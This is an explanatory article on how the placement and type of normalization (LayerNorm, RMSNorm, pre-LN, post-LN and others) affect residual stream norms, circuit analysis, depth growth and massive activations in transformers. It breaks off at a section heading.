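# How the placement and type of normalization affect residual stream norms in transformers

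## The residual stream and the scale that normalization divides by

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Transformers also contain normalization layers, which bring a vector to a standard size by dividing it by a number that depends on the vector. Their original purpose was to keep training stable.

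The first transformer, from 2017, normalized after each sublayer. Most later models normalize before each sublayer, and several recent ones do both. This placement determines whether a token's vector can keep growing from layer to layer. It also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model's internals produce its answers, because normalization divides the vector by its scale, which is a nonlinear step between almost every pair of components.

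### A running sum

A token's vector starts as an embedding, which the model looks up in a learned table. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case, the vector has 768 entries. Each sublayer then computes a vector of the same size and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector that accumulates in this way the residual stream, and a sublayer's addition to it is a write. For the GPT-2 family and similar models, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives the stream at any layer as an exact sum:

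x = embedding + position vector + all writes so far

Some models have no position vector. An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, and its write to the residual stream is the sum of their writes.

The sum is useful because, apart from normalization, a component's first operation on the stream is a matrix multiplication, and for any matrix R, R(a + b) = Ra + Rb. The input to a late component therefore splits into one term for each earlier component, and anyone with access to the model can compute each component's contribution. The same holds at the end of the network, where a final matrix turns the stream into logits, the scores for every possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum with one term per head, one per MLP block and one for the embedding.

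This makes it possible to trace circuits, which are sets of components whose joint effect explains some behavior of the model. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit as a graph whose nodes are components, or the features they represent, and whose edges are the flow of information between them. The standard example is induction. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later another "Mrs", many models predict "Dalloway" again. An early head writes into the residual stream at the first "Dalloway" that the previous token was "Mrs". A later head, the induction head, uses this information to attend from the second "Mrs" to that "Dalloway", and raises the score of "Dalloway" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues examine the link between two such heads by multiplying the output matrix of the first with the input matrix of the second,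 a product they call virtual weights. Wang applies the same idea to all of GPT-2 small, scoring about 630 million pairs of components from the weights alone.

The residual stream is an exact sum of writes, but each write depends nonlinearly on earlier ones through attention patterns and activation functions. Elhage and colleagues kept mostly to models without MLP blocks, where they had more success. They also left normalization out of their main equations, as did Barez and colleagues five years later. Whether that omission is harmless depends on what normalization does.

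### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two kinds of normalization are in common use. For a vector x with d entries, LayerNorm is

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the mean of the entries and σ = √((1/d) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² + ε) is their standard deviation. The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ε is a tiny constant, around 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias:

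RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, with r = √((1/d) Σxᵢ² + ε)

Here r is the root mean square of the entries. RMSNorm is now the usual choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen among the model families that use it. The scale is the denominator, σ or r, which the model computes separately for each token at each normalization layer.

For example, suppose x = (9, 1, 3, 3), every gain is 1, the bias is 0, and ε is ignored. The mean is 4, so LayerNorm first subtracts 4 and gets (5, −3, −1, −1). The squares of these numbers average 36/4 = 9, so the scale is 3 and the result is (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33). RMSNorm uses the original entries, whose squares average 100/4 = 25, so the scale is 5 and the result is (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6).

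Both results have a Euclidean length, or norm, of 2, which is √d for d = 4. In Ferrando and colleagues' geometric description of LayerNorm, subtracting the mean projects the vector onto a plane, and the division then puts it on a sphere of radius √d. The scale in RMSNorm is the norm of x divided by √d (here 10/2 = 5). In LayerNorm, it is the norm of the centered vector divided by √d. So wherever a model normalizes the residual stream itself, doubling the stream's norm doubles the scale.

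### What the weights can absorb

Most of LayerNorm is simple enough to disappear into the neighboring weights. Suppose the next operation multiplies by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector and D the diagonal matrix that holds the gain. Then

W · LayerNorm(x) + b = (1/σ(x)) · (W D C) x + (Wβ + b)

The product W D C and the vector Wβ + b do not depend on the input, so an analyst can compute them once and store them in place of W and b, which is called folding. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) describes when one can instead center the weights of earlier linear layers, so that the vector already has mean zero when it reaches the normalization and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm. This fails if an operation such as ReLU or softmax comes between those layers and the normalization and changes the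 mean.

Folding leaves the model's output unchanged but changes the matrices researchers examine. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that TransformerLens, a software library that much of the field uses, used to fold weights by default on loading. Version 3.0.0, from April 2026, introduced a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks otherwise, and version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September. Two studies of the same model may therefore report different weights.

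After folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm still multiply each token's vector x by the number 1/σ(x). No fixed matrix can do this, because σ(x) depends on x. If x doubles, a matrix's output doubles, but the normalized vector stays the same because σ(x) doubles too. Elhage and colleagues point out that batch normalization, an older method, doesn't have this problem. Its mean and variance are fixed after training, so it folds away completely.

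### Freezing the scale

The common way around this is to freeze the scale. The analyst runs the model on a text, records the scale at each normalization layer for each token, and then treats the recorded numbers as constants. Normalization becomes a linear map (plus a constant, if there is a bias), which the analyst can apply to each write separately. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) stresses that freezing the scale does not alter the result of the run, since the model would have computed the same number. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses the same step on the final RMSNorm to split the logits into one term per module.

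Suppose the vector (9, 1, 3, 3) is the sum of an embedding (1, 1, 0, 2), an attention write (5, 0, 1, 1) and an MLP write (3, 0, 2, 0). With the RMSNorm scale frozen at 5, the embedding contributes (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.4) to the normalized vector, the attention write contributes (1, 0, 0.2, 0.2) and the MLP write contributes (0.6, 0, 0.4, 0). These add up to (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6).

Freezing the normalization scale gives an exact account of what each write contributes in a single run. That account may not hold for other tokens, and it may not correctly predict what the model would do if one of the writes were missing.

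### Growth, spread and response to intervention

People who call normalization an obstacle to circuit analysis can mean three things. The norm of the stream, and the scale with it, may rise with depth. At a given layer, the scale may differ between tokens and between prompts. The scale may also change when someone removes or alters a component. The designs in use differ on each of these.

Growth is the most visible of the three and, for this purpose, the least important. If a model's scale is 1 at the first layer, 10 in the middle and 100 near the end, but the same for every token, then normalization in the middle layer divides by 10. This is a linear operation, so the layer's weights can absorb it as they do the gain. A separate constant for each layer therefore accounts for growth entirely. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) uses this fact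 to remove normalization by gradually replacing the computed scale with one fixed number per layer, after which the whole normalization folds into the next matrix.

No single constant can account for spread, because the right scale differs from token to token. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the computed scale in GPT-2 models with each layer's average. This would have changed nothing if all tokens had the same scale, but replacing it in all layers at once ruined the models. The team had to replace it one normalization layer at a time and retrain in between. During retraining, they also penalized the squared difference between each token's scale and a common target to reduce the spread directly.

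How much spread in the scale matters depends on the question. Wang observes that the scale multiplies everything that enters a given component by the same number, so it cannot change which earlier component contributes most to that input. But a path through several layers picks up a factor of 1/σ at each step, so its overall strength is uncertain to the degree that the scales vary. Elhage and colleagues had already named the resulting difficulty of comparing paths through different sets of layers as the main drawback of their treatment. Freezing the scale removes the uncertainty for one token in one prompt, but it doesn't help someone who wants to read a circuit off the weights without choosing a prompt.

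The scale changes in response to interventions, which can distort even the analysis of a single token. In the example, removing the attention write (5, 0, 1, 1) leaves (4, 1, 2, 2) and halves the root mean square from 5 to 2.5. Each remaining write therefore contributes twice as much to the normalized vector. The table compares the two ways of calculating the result.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
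|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized vector before removal | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After removal, scale frozen at 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After removal, scale recomputed as 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Removing the write lowers the first entry by 1 if the scale is frozen, but by only 0.2 if it is recomputed. With the recomputed scale, the second entry doubles even though the removed write had a zero there, and the last two entries rise instead of falling as they do with the frozen scale.

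Researchers disagree about whether to freeze the scale or recompute it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats the rescaling as a form of self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for a missing component and so hides its importance. It therefore holds the scale constant when computing gradients. For the final normalization layer, Baroni and colleagues instead treat the recomputed result as the true direct effect on the logits and the frozen one as an approximation, which in GPT-2 small is off by about half the size of the effect on average. The two calculations seem to measure different things. Freezing the scale gives a component's share of what the model actually computed, while recomputing it gives the direct effect of removing the component, so the choice matters unless the scale barely changes.

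With RMSNorm, removing a write w from a stream x changes the scale by a fraction of at most ‖w‖/‖x‖, where the bars denote the norm. In the example, this ratio is 0.52 and the scale fell by 0.5. Removing a write with a much smaller norm than the stream can therefore barely change the scale, even in a model where the scale varies widely between tokens. Conversely, removing a large write can change the scale even in a design that gives every token the same norm.

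### Where each design normalizes

The designs differ in which vector they normalize. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee et al., 2025) compares pre-LN and post-LN with a design that normalizes both the input and the output of each sublayer. Each formula below gives the new value of the stream x, where F is a sublayer and Norm is either LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

| Design | New stream | Vector that sets the scale |
|---|---|---|
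| Pre-LN | x + F(Norm(x)) | the stream before the sublayer |
| Post-LN | Norm(x + F(x)) | the stream after the addition |
| Output normalization | x + Norm(F(x)) | the sublayer's output |
| Sandwich norm or Peri-LN | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | the stream, and separately the output |
| Fixed length (such as nGPT) | ρ · (x + u) / ‖x + u‖ | the stream after the update |

In the last row, ρ is the fixed length and u is an update derived from the sublayer's output. Post-LN is similar, but its learned gain and bias act after the division and can change the norm again.

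The position of the division also affects the running sum. In pre-LN, the residual path contains only additions, so an early layer's write reaches the last layer unchanged. Post-LN and fixed-length designs divide the whole stream at every update. If the scales are held fixed, the stream is still a sum of contributions, but each contribution has been divided by every scale applied since it was added.

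Output normalization rescales each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a head's raw output differs from what it contributes to the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports this discrepancy in OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two open models that normalize sublayer outputs. The heads' raw outputs added up to 3.05 times the correct total. Multiplying each output by the gain and dividing by the recorded scale brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama-3.1, a pre-LN model, needed no correction.

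## Why the norm grows with depth in pre-LN transformers

In a pre-LN transformer, each sublayer only adds its output to the residual stream, so the architecture sets no limit on the stream's norm. How fast the norm grows depends on how large these outputs are and whether they are aligned with the stream or orthogonal to it.

### The arithmetic of adding writes

Adding a write w to a stream x changes the squared norm as follows:

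‖x + w‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖w‖² + 2 x·w

The dot product x·w is zero if the write w is orthogonal to the stream x, positive if w points partly along x, and negative if w partly cancels x.

Suppose the stream starts with norm 1 and every write has norm 1. If each write is orthogonal to the stream, it adds 1 to the squared norm, so the norm after n writes is √(n + 1). If each write points in the same direction as the stream, the norm after n writes is n + 1. For the norm to grow exponentially, the writes must grow in proportion to the stream. To multiply the stream's norm by 1.045, a write needs 4.5% of that norm if it points in the same direction as the stream, or about 30% if it is orthogonal.

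| Each write | Norm after 24 writes | After 99 | After 199 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 1, orthogonal to the stream | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Norm 1, along the stream | 25 | 100 | 200 |
| 4.5% of the stream's norm, along the stream | 2.9 | 78 | 6,400 |

Many papers report the variance of the stream's entries instead of the norm. Because variance is a squared quantity, a linear rise in variance with depth means that the norm rises only as the square root of depth.

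### Before training

Independent random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost orthogonal, so an untrained model should follow the first row of the table. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a simplified transformer with one attention head, square weight matrices and attention that weights all tokens equally. If the embedding has an expected squared norm of d, the expected squared norm after l layers is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d.

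The two bounds come from how much a single layer can add to the squared norm of the residual stream. The weights are random with mean zero, so the dot product between the stream and each block's output is zero on average, and their squared norms add. Each block's normalized input has squared norm d. In the MLP block, the first matrix preserves this on average, the ReLU halves it by setting negative entries to zero, and the second matrix preserves what remains, so the output has squared norm d/2. The attention block averages the normalized vectors of all tokens, so its output has a squared norm between 0, if those vectors cancel, and d, if they are identical. Each layer therefore adds between d/2 and 3d/2.

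In a 48-layer model, this means the norm ends up 5 to 8.5 times as large as it began. Most of the rise happens early, and the last 24 layers multiply the norm by only 1.4.

This growth helped make pre-LN popular. Xiong and colleagues also showed that LayerNorm's derivative shrinks in proportion to 1/‖x‖. In a pre-LN model with L layers, the large stream before the final normalization therefore reduces their bound on the last layer's gradient by a factor of √L. Because the gradients near the output were smaller, they could train pre-LN models for translation and language modeling without warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero.

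In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) dropped several of the simplifications and accounted for repeated tokens, correlated outputs and dropout. They again found that the variance rises linearly with depth at initialization, and they confirmed this in a 192-layer model. Their formulas stayed within 10% of the measured values for models of up to 768 layers.

### What training does to the growth

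Training usually changes the shape of the curve. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the average norm of the residual stream grows nearly exponentially from about layer 5 to layer 41, by a factor of about 1.045 per layer. Over 48 layers, that rate would increase the norm eightfold and the variance 68-fold. The averages are taken over all tokens in dozens of prompts, excluding the special token at the start.

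An eightfold increase is within the range for an untrained 48-layer model in the simplified setting above, but more of GPT-2 XL's growth happens in the later layers. At 4.5% per layer, its last 24 layers multiply the norm by 2.9, compared with 1.4 in the untrained model. GPT-2 XL's writes would also be too small to cause this growth if they were orthogonal to the stream, so they must point partly along it.

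Kim and colleagues tracked a pre-LN model with 1.5 billion parameters from initialization through its first 6.3 billion training tokens. At first the variance grew roughly linearly with depth, but as training went on its growth with depth became exponential. They saw the same trend at other model sizes. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar development in a model with 130 million parameters. The variance stayed fairly stable in the early layers, but in the deep layers it rose sharply after about 2,000 training steps, reaching as much as 175 in the last layer.

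The norm does not grow exponentially in every model. It grows faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models, and it falls over part of the depth in some EleutherAI models. Kedia and colleagues found that the variance in a 48-layer pre-LN model still rose linearly with depth after 100,000 training steps, as their theory for untrained models predicts. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' result. The two teams used different training settings and may have averaged over different tokens, which matters because a few tokens with massive activations can dominate an average.

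### Where the growth comes from

A sublayer in a pre-LN model takes only the normalized stream as input, so the output it adds to the stream does not depend on the stream's norm. If all layers had weights of similar size, their outputs would also be similar in size, and the norm could grow at most linearly with depth.

The theory of Sun and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, although they describe the growth as exponential. They derive that, up to constants, each layer turns a variance of σ² into σ²(1 + 1/σ) = σ² + σ. Taking the square root shows that σ rises by about 1/2 per layer. The variance therefore grows as the square of depth, well below their exponential upper bound. Exponential growth would require larger weights or gains in later layers.

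In GPT-2 XL, the growth of block outputs with depth is at least partly built into the weights. In the attention blocks, the product of the value and output matrices, which determines how a head transforms what it reads, grows with depth at about the same rate as the attention writes. When every MLP block receives random vectors of the same size, the outputs grow between layers 30 and 43 at the same rate as the real MLP writes, even though the inputs contain no information about the layer. Random vectors are an imperfect substitute for real inputs, because they activate about four times as many neurons and produce much larger outputs.

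A model can also store the growth in its gains. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 trained language models from nine families. In most, the gains before the MLP block changed steadily with depth, usually growing. In Llama-2 7B, about 99% of the gain's entries followed a single rising curve. The gains before the attention block showed no clear pattern, nor did those before the MLP block in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B. Srivastava and Kanan interpret the steady change as a code for each layer's depth. A simpler reading is that later layers need larger gains to have any effect on a residual stream whose norm has grown.

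### Why training might favor it

One proposed reason is that old information is easier to overshadow than to cancel. To remove a vector v written by an early layer, a later layer would have to write −v, but it receives v divided by the normalization scale. If its weights multiply this input by −5, it removes v completely when the scale is 5. When the scale is 6, a sixth of v remains, and when the scale is 4, the layer overshoots and leaves −v/4. Exact removal works only if the scale is the same for every token or the layer can determine the scale some other way.

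A layer can write new information at a larger size without knowing what earlier layers wrote. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, the size of an old write relative to the stream halves about every 16 layers, even if no layer removes it. If information has to last longer, a later component must write it again.

The observations fit this explanation but don't prove it. The norm of the special token at the start of a prompt follows a different curve from that of other tokens. This token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every prompt, and the model could learn its exact scale. The models whose norm falls with depth show that cancellation is possible for other tokens too, perhaps because those models can predict the scale well enough. A direct test would be to train models in which later layers have access to the scale and check whether the growth disappears.

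*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a related argument. If L earlier layers have each written an independent vector of norm 1, the stream has a norm of about √L, so the next layer must write a vector of about that size to overwrite it. That write makes overwriting the stream harder for the following layer. If every layer wrote an orthogonal vector as long as the stream, the norm would double every two layers. The norm grows far more slowly in GPT-2 XL, so most of its layers adjust the stream rather than overwrite it.

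The training objective does little to prevent this growth. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, treat the layers as steps in time and training as a search for the best sequence of writes to the stream. The loss depends only on the stream's final state, so it doesn't penalize large writes along the way. They prove that without a further constraint, the problem has solutions with arbitrarily large writes.

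Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training runs use, is such a constraint. If late layers need large weights to make large writes, the penalty should limit their writes the most. Kan and colleagues prove that, with weight decay, the average size of the final stream's entries is at most proportional to (1 + C)^D, where D is the number of layers and C depends on the strength of the penalty. This bound rules out unlimited growth but allows exponential growth, which Kim and colleagues observed with a weight decay coefficient of 0.033. A likely reason the penalty has so little effect is that many training setups exempt the gains from it, so a model can enlarge its writes without enlarging its weight matrices. *Learning in Compact Spaces* also identifies the gains as the probable source of large writes.

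### Late layers that barely turn the stream

The next normalization removes the stream's length, so a write affects later layers only if it changes the stream's direction. A write w orthogonal to the stream x turns it by an angle whose tangent is ‖w‖/‖x‖. If every such write has norm 1 and the stream starts at norm 1, the first write turns the stream by 45 degrees and the hundredth by less than 6. Under exponential growth, the ratio and the angle stay constant. For example, orthogonal writes with 30% of the stream's norm turn it by about 17 degrees at every depth. Late layers therefore lose influence when their writes grow more slowly than the stream, regardless of how large the stream is.

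Sun and colleagues call the weakness of late layers the curse of depth. They removed one layer at a time from trained models, without retraining, and measured the loss in accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In the pre-LN models Llama-2, DeepSeek and Qwen3, removing a single late layer usually changed accuracy little and sometimes raised it, while removing an early one lowered it severely. They also measured the distance between the residual streams at different layers, defined as the angle between them divided by 180 degrees and averaged over 256,000 tokens. This distance was close to zero between neighboring layers in the last third of Llama-2 13B. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers were less than 0.2, or 36 degrees, from the layer before.

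One experiment compared two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalization was placed. In the pre-LN model, most layers after the first could be removed with little loss in performance, whereas the post-LN model depended more on its late layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers in pre-LN models, from 12 to 32. The deeper models had a higher variance at the last layer, and their layers were less effective on average.

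Pre-LN does seem to weaken late layers, then, but the mathematical explanation by Sun and colleagues is less convincing. The derivative of a pre-LN sublayer is

I + F′(Norm(x)) · Norm′(x)

where I is the identity matrix and the primes stand for derivatives. The last factor shrinks as 1/σ, so with a large enough scale only I remains, and the layer passes on its input almost unchanged. This holds if F′ stays the same size. If the stream grows because later layers have larger weights, as in GPT-2 XL, then F′ grows as well and can offset the larger scale. Sun and colleagues also show that the derivatives in Llama-2 7B look more and more like the identity with depth, but they average them over tokens, and the average can hide changes that differ from token to token.

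Small changes may also be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that many layers do similar work and average out each other's errors. In that case, removing one layer would do little harm even though the layers matter as a group. The paper still describes this as an inefficient use of depth.

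Removing a single component that adds little to a residual stream with a large norm barely changes the normalization scale, so treating the scale as fixed is a good approximation in circuit analysis. The approximation does not hold for removing many such components at once, or for removing an early component whose output later layers have used.

### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues limit this growth with LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input of layer l by a fixed factor of 1/√l and adds no parameters. The sublayers of layer 16, for example, receive an input a quarter as large as in ordinary pre-LN. With smaller inputs, the sublayers add smaller outputs to the residual stream. In the model with 130 million parameters, the last layer's variance leveled off at about 25 instead of reaching 175.

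The method also improved the models' predictions. The table gives their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Pre-LN | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model after 20 billion tokens from 2.69 to 2.50. Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method at a given size, which could have favored one of them. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the rate separately for each method at smaller sizes and extrapolated it to 1.3 billion parameters. At that size, LayerNorm Scaling still had a higher average accuracy than pre-LN on seven tasks, 50.9% against 48.0%.

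It is doubtful that LayerNorm Scaling works by making late layers more influential. In Sun and colleagues' approximation, layer k with the scaling raises the variance from σ² to σ² + σ/√k, so the variance grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically. But each layer also adds less to the residual stream, so layer k raises the variance by a fraction of only about 1/k, compared with about 2/k in ordinary pre-LN. With weights of fixed size, late layers would therefore have less relative influence than without the scaling, and any improvement would have to come from how the weights develop in training.

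Measurements conflict on whether LayerNorm Scaling helps models use their depth. When Sun and colleagues removed single layers from their 130-million-parameter model, late layers mattered more with the scaling than without it. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no such benefit on three measures of depth use, and reported that the scaling moved computation toward earlier layers.

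Srivastava and Kanan found that training largely undoes the scaling. In their 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, the prescribed factor falls from 1 at the first layer to about 0.2 at the last. The learned gains compensated by keeping the combined factor at the attention input at or above about 0.75 of its first-layer value.

Sun and colleagues also tested scaled initialization, which starts some weight matrices at a smaller size and leaves them free to grow. In the 130-million-parameter model, it lowered the perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04, about 70% of the improvement from LayerNorm Scaling, but the last layer's variance still climbed to as much as 175. Most of the benefit at this model size was therefore possible without a smaller stream at the end of training, which suggests that the stream's final size is not what matters most.

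Depth also limits LayerNorm Scaling. Srivastava and Kanan trained very narrow models with 48 to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even at their best learning rate, whereas ordinary pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers at a fixed learning rate.

The same paper proposes LayerRoPE, which lets the residual norm grow even more. All layers share one gain vector for each place where they read from or write to the stream, and the model learns how to scale and rotate that vector with depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, it learned to shrink what later layers read and to enlarge what they write, by a factor of 6 to 25 between the first layer and the last. The stream ended with four times the variance of ordinary pre-LN and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss of the methods compared, and needed an estimated 3.4 times less computation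 than pre-LN to reach the same loss. A large residual norm evidently does not prevent a model from using its depth, but LayerRoPE changes several things at once, so this result does not prove that a larger norm is better.

### Replacing the single sum

Attention Residuals replace the residual stream's running sum with a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier writes, which the model computes anew for each sublayer. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the weights as coming from a softmax, so they add up to 1 and the norm of the average can't exceed that of the largest vector in it, however deep the model is. In *Attention Residuals*, Kimi Team (2026) trained a model with 48 billion parameters this way on 1.4 trillion tokens and found that the size of the outputs varied less with depth. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a variant that needs fewer resources, which sums the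 writes within each group of four layers and averages over the groups.

Hyper-Connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams that the model mixes. Srivastava and Kanan mention a later version that constrains the mixing to preserve the size of the signal.

Attention Residuals bound the norm but make circuit analysis harder. In pre-LN, every earlier write enters a sublayer's input with the same weight, and only the scale differs between tokens. With Attention Residuals, each earlier write has its own weight, which also differs between tokens, so an analyst would have to freeze all of these weights at each sublayer instead of a single scale.

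## Why some tokens have much larger norms than others

In most pre-LN models, the first token has a far larger norm than the rest, so one constant scale per layer is not enough for all tokens. Baroni and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. At layer 3, attention raises the first token's norm from about 500 to 3,600, and its norm is typically close to ten times that of other tokens.

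In the version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the first token's norm stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer. The penalty on uneven scales during fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the norm also evened out in runs without that penalty. The fixed scale probably matters too, because LayerNorm removes a tenfold difference in norm before the next sublayer, while dividing by a constant would leave the first token's input ten times too long.

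A norm this large usually comes from a few entries of the vector, called massive activations. The usual definition, from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), requires an absolute value that is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

### What one token does to an average

Suppose the first token of a prompt has a scale of 10 and every other token has a scale of 1. The table gives statistics over the whole prompt.

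| Tokens in the prompt | Average scale | Average squared scale | Standard deviation of the scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.90 | 10.9 | 2.70 |
| 64 | 1.14 | 2.55 | 1.12 |
| 512 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 0.40 |

In the short prompt, the average scale is not close to that of any token. In the long prompt, it is close to the scale shared by 511 of the 512 tokens, but the standard deviation makes the scales look widely spread. The outlier distorts averages of squares the most, such as the variances in many papers.

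Analysts therefore often exclude the first position. Baroni and colleagues computed the common scale they pushed all tokens toward without position 0 and the end-of-text token, both of which consistently have a higher variance in GPT-2.

Later tokens still attend to the first token even when an analyst leaves it out of an average. If every prompt starts with the same special token, though, the analyst could give the first position its own constant at each layer.

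This would not cover every case, since massive activations also appear on numerals such as "0" and "2" in Llama-2 70B. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found them on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in some Gemma 3 and Falcon models.

### How a pre-LN model produces a massive activation

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how massive activations develop in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to its normalized vector in every prompt. In the early layers, these maps turn the vector toward one particular direction. In seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so elsewhere. Periods and newlines can develop them later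 in a text because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

An MLP block then amplifies that direction. In these models, the block multiplies its input by two matrices and multiplies the two results entry by entry, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For the few entries that become massive, the write is approximately

wₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x̂)²

where x̂ is the normalized input, s is the direction that triggers the effect, and λₖ is a very large constant that depends on the weights. A token twice as closely aligned with s receives a value four times as large, while an orthogonal token receives almost nothing. The affected entries share nearly the same s, so they rise together and keep fixed ratios.

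These values persist in the residual stream until a late layer cancels them, because later writes to the same entries are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP block of layer 7 writes them, and the MLP blocks of the last two layers write values of similar size with the opposite sign.

In between, each input normalization shrinks the token's other entries. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of size 0.5, and one of them grows to 1,000. The RMSNorm scale rises from 0.5 to 15.6. After normalization, the large entry is just under 64, the maximum possible before the gain is applied (√4,096), and each of the others is 0.03 instead of 1. Different tokens with the same massive entries therefore give the next sublayer almost identical inputs.

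An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. High-norm tokens give the head a nearly constant input, so their keys are also nearly constant, and many heads' queries match them. A token that attracts attention in this way, regardless of its meaning, is called an attention sink. Its value vector, which determines what a head copies from it, is usually small, so the head adds little to the residual stream.

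Owen and colleagues tested how much models depend on the massive values. Setting them to zero in Llama-2 7B raised perplexity from 5.13 to 8,977, but setting them to their average left it at 5.13. So the model depends on the values, but not on their small differences between prompts. Setting them to zero in Falcon-2 11B raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28, so that model depends on them much less.

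The large write can also come from different components. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds an abrupt jump in one layer and attributes it to RMSNorm and the MLP weights together, but in GPT-2 Medium the largest jump comes from attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained a model with only attention blocks. Its largest activation built up over several layers and reached 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

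### Why training favors a large norm

Pre-LN sublayers receive only the direction of the residual stream. Once the massive entries dominate a token's vector, making them larger barely changes what the next sublayer computes, so it is hard to explain values in the thousands by the forward pass alone.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. The gradient that reaches a token's value vector is the sum of later tokens' gradients, each weighted by that later token's attention to it. If 500 later tokens have the same gradient and each places half its attention on the first token, the first token's value vector receives 250 times that gradient. In the models the paper examines, the first token's gradient at the attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31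 tokens. A large norm reduces this gradient as it passes to earlier layers, because the derivative of normalization shrinks as the norm grows.

To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradient through small value vectors. In a model with 300 million parameters, this lowered the first token's excess gradient from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank, but the attention sinks remained. The intervention also shrank the value vectors, so they ran a control that changed only the backward pass and got a similar result. This is good evidence that gradients contribute to massive activations, at least in Llama-like models of up to a billion parameters.

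Large entries may also be useful in the forward pass. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) argues that a model uses them to shrink the rest of the normalized vector. In Qwen3-235B, one entry is large on most tokens, not just the first. In models that rely on this effect, the gain for such entries can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of 1, so they raise the scale but contribute almost nothing to the normalization's output. Freezing the scale would give the component that writes such an entry almost no credit, although removing that component would enlarge the other normalized entries.

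When Qiu and colleagues capped a 2-billion-parameter model's activations at 100, training diverged. A cap of 1,000 raised the final loss only from 1.964 to 1.970.

### How massive activations develop during training

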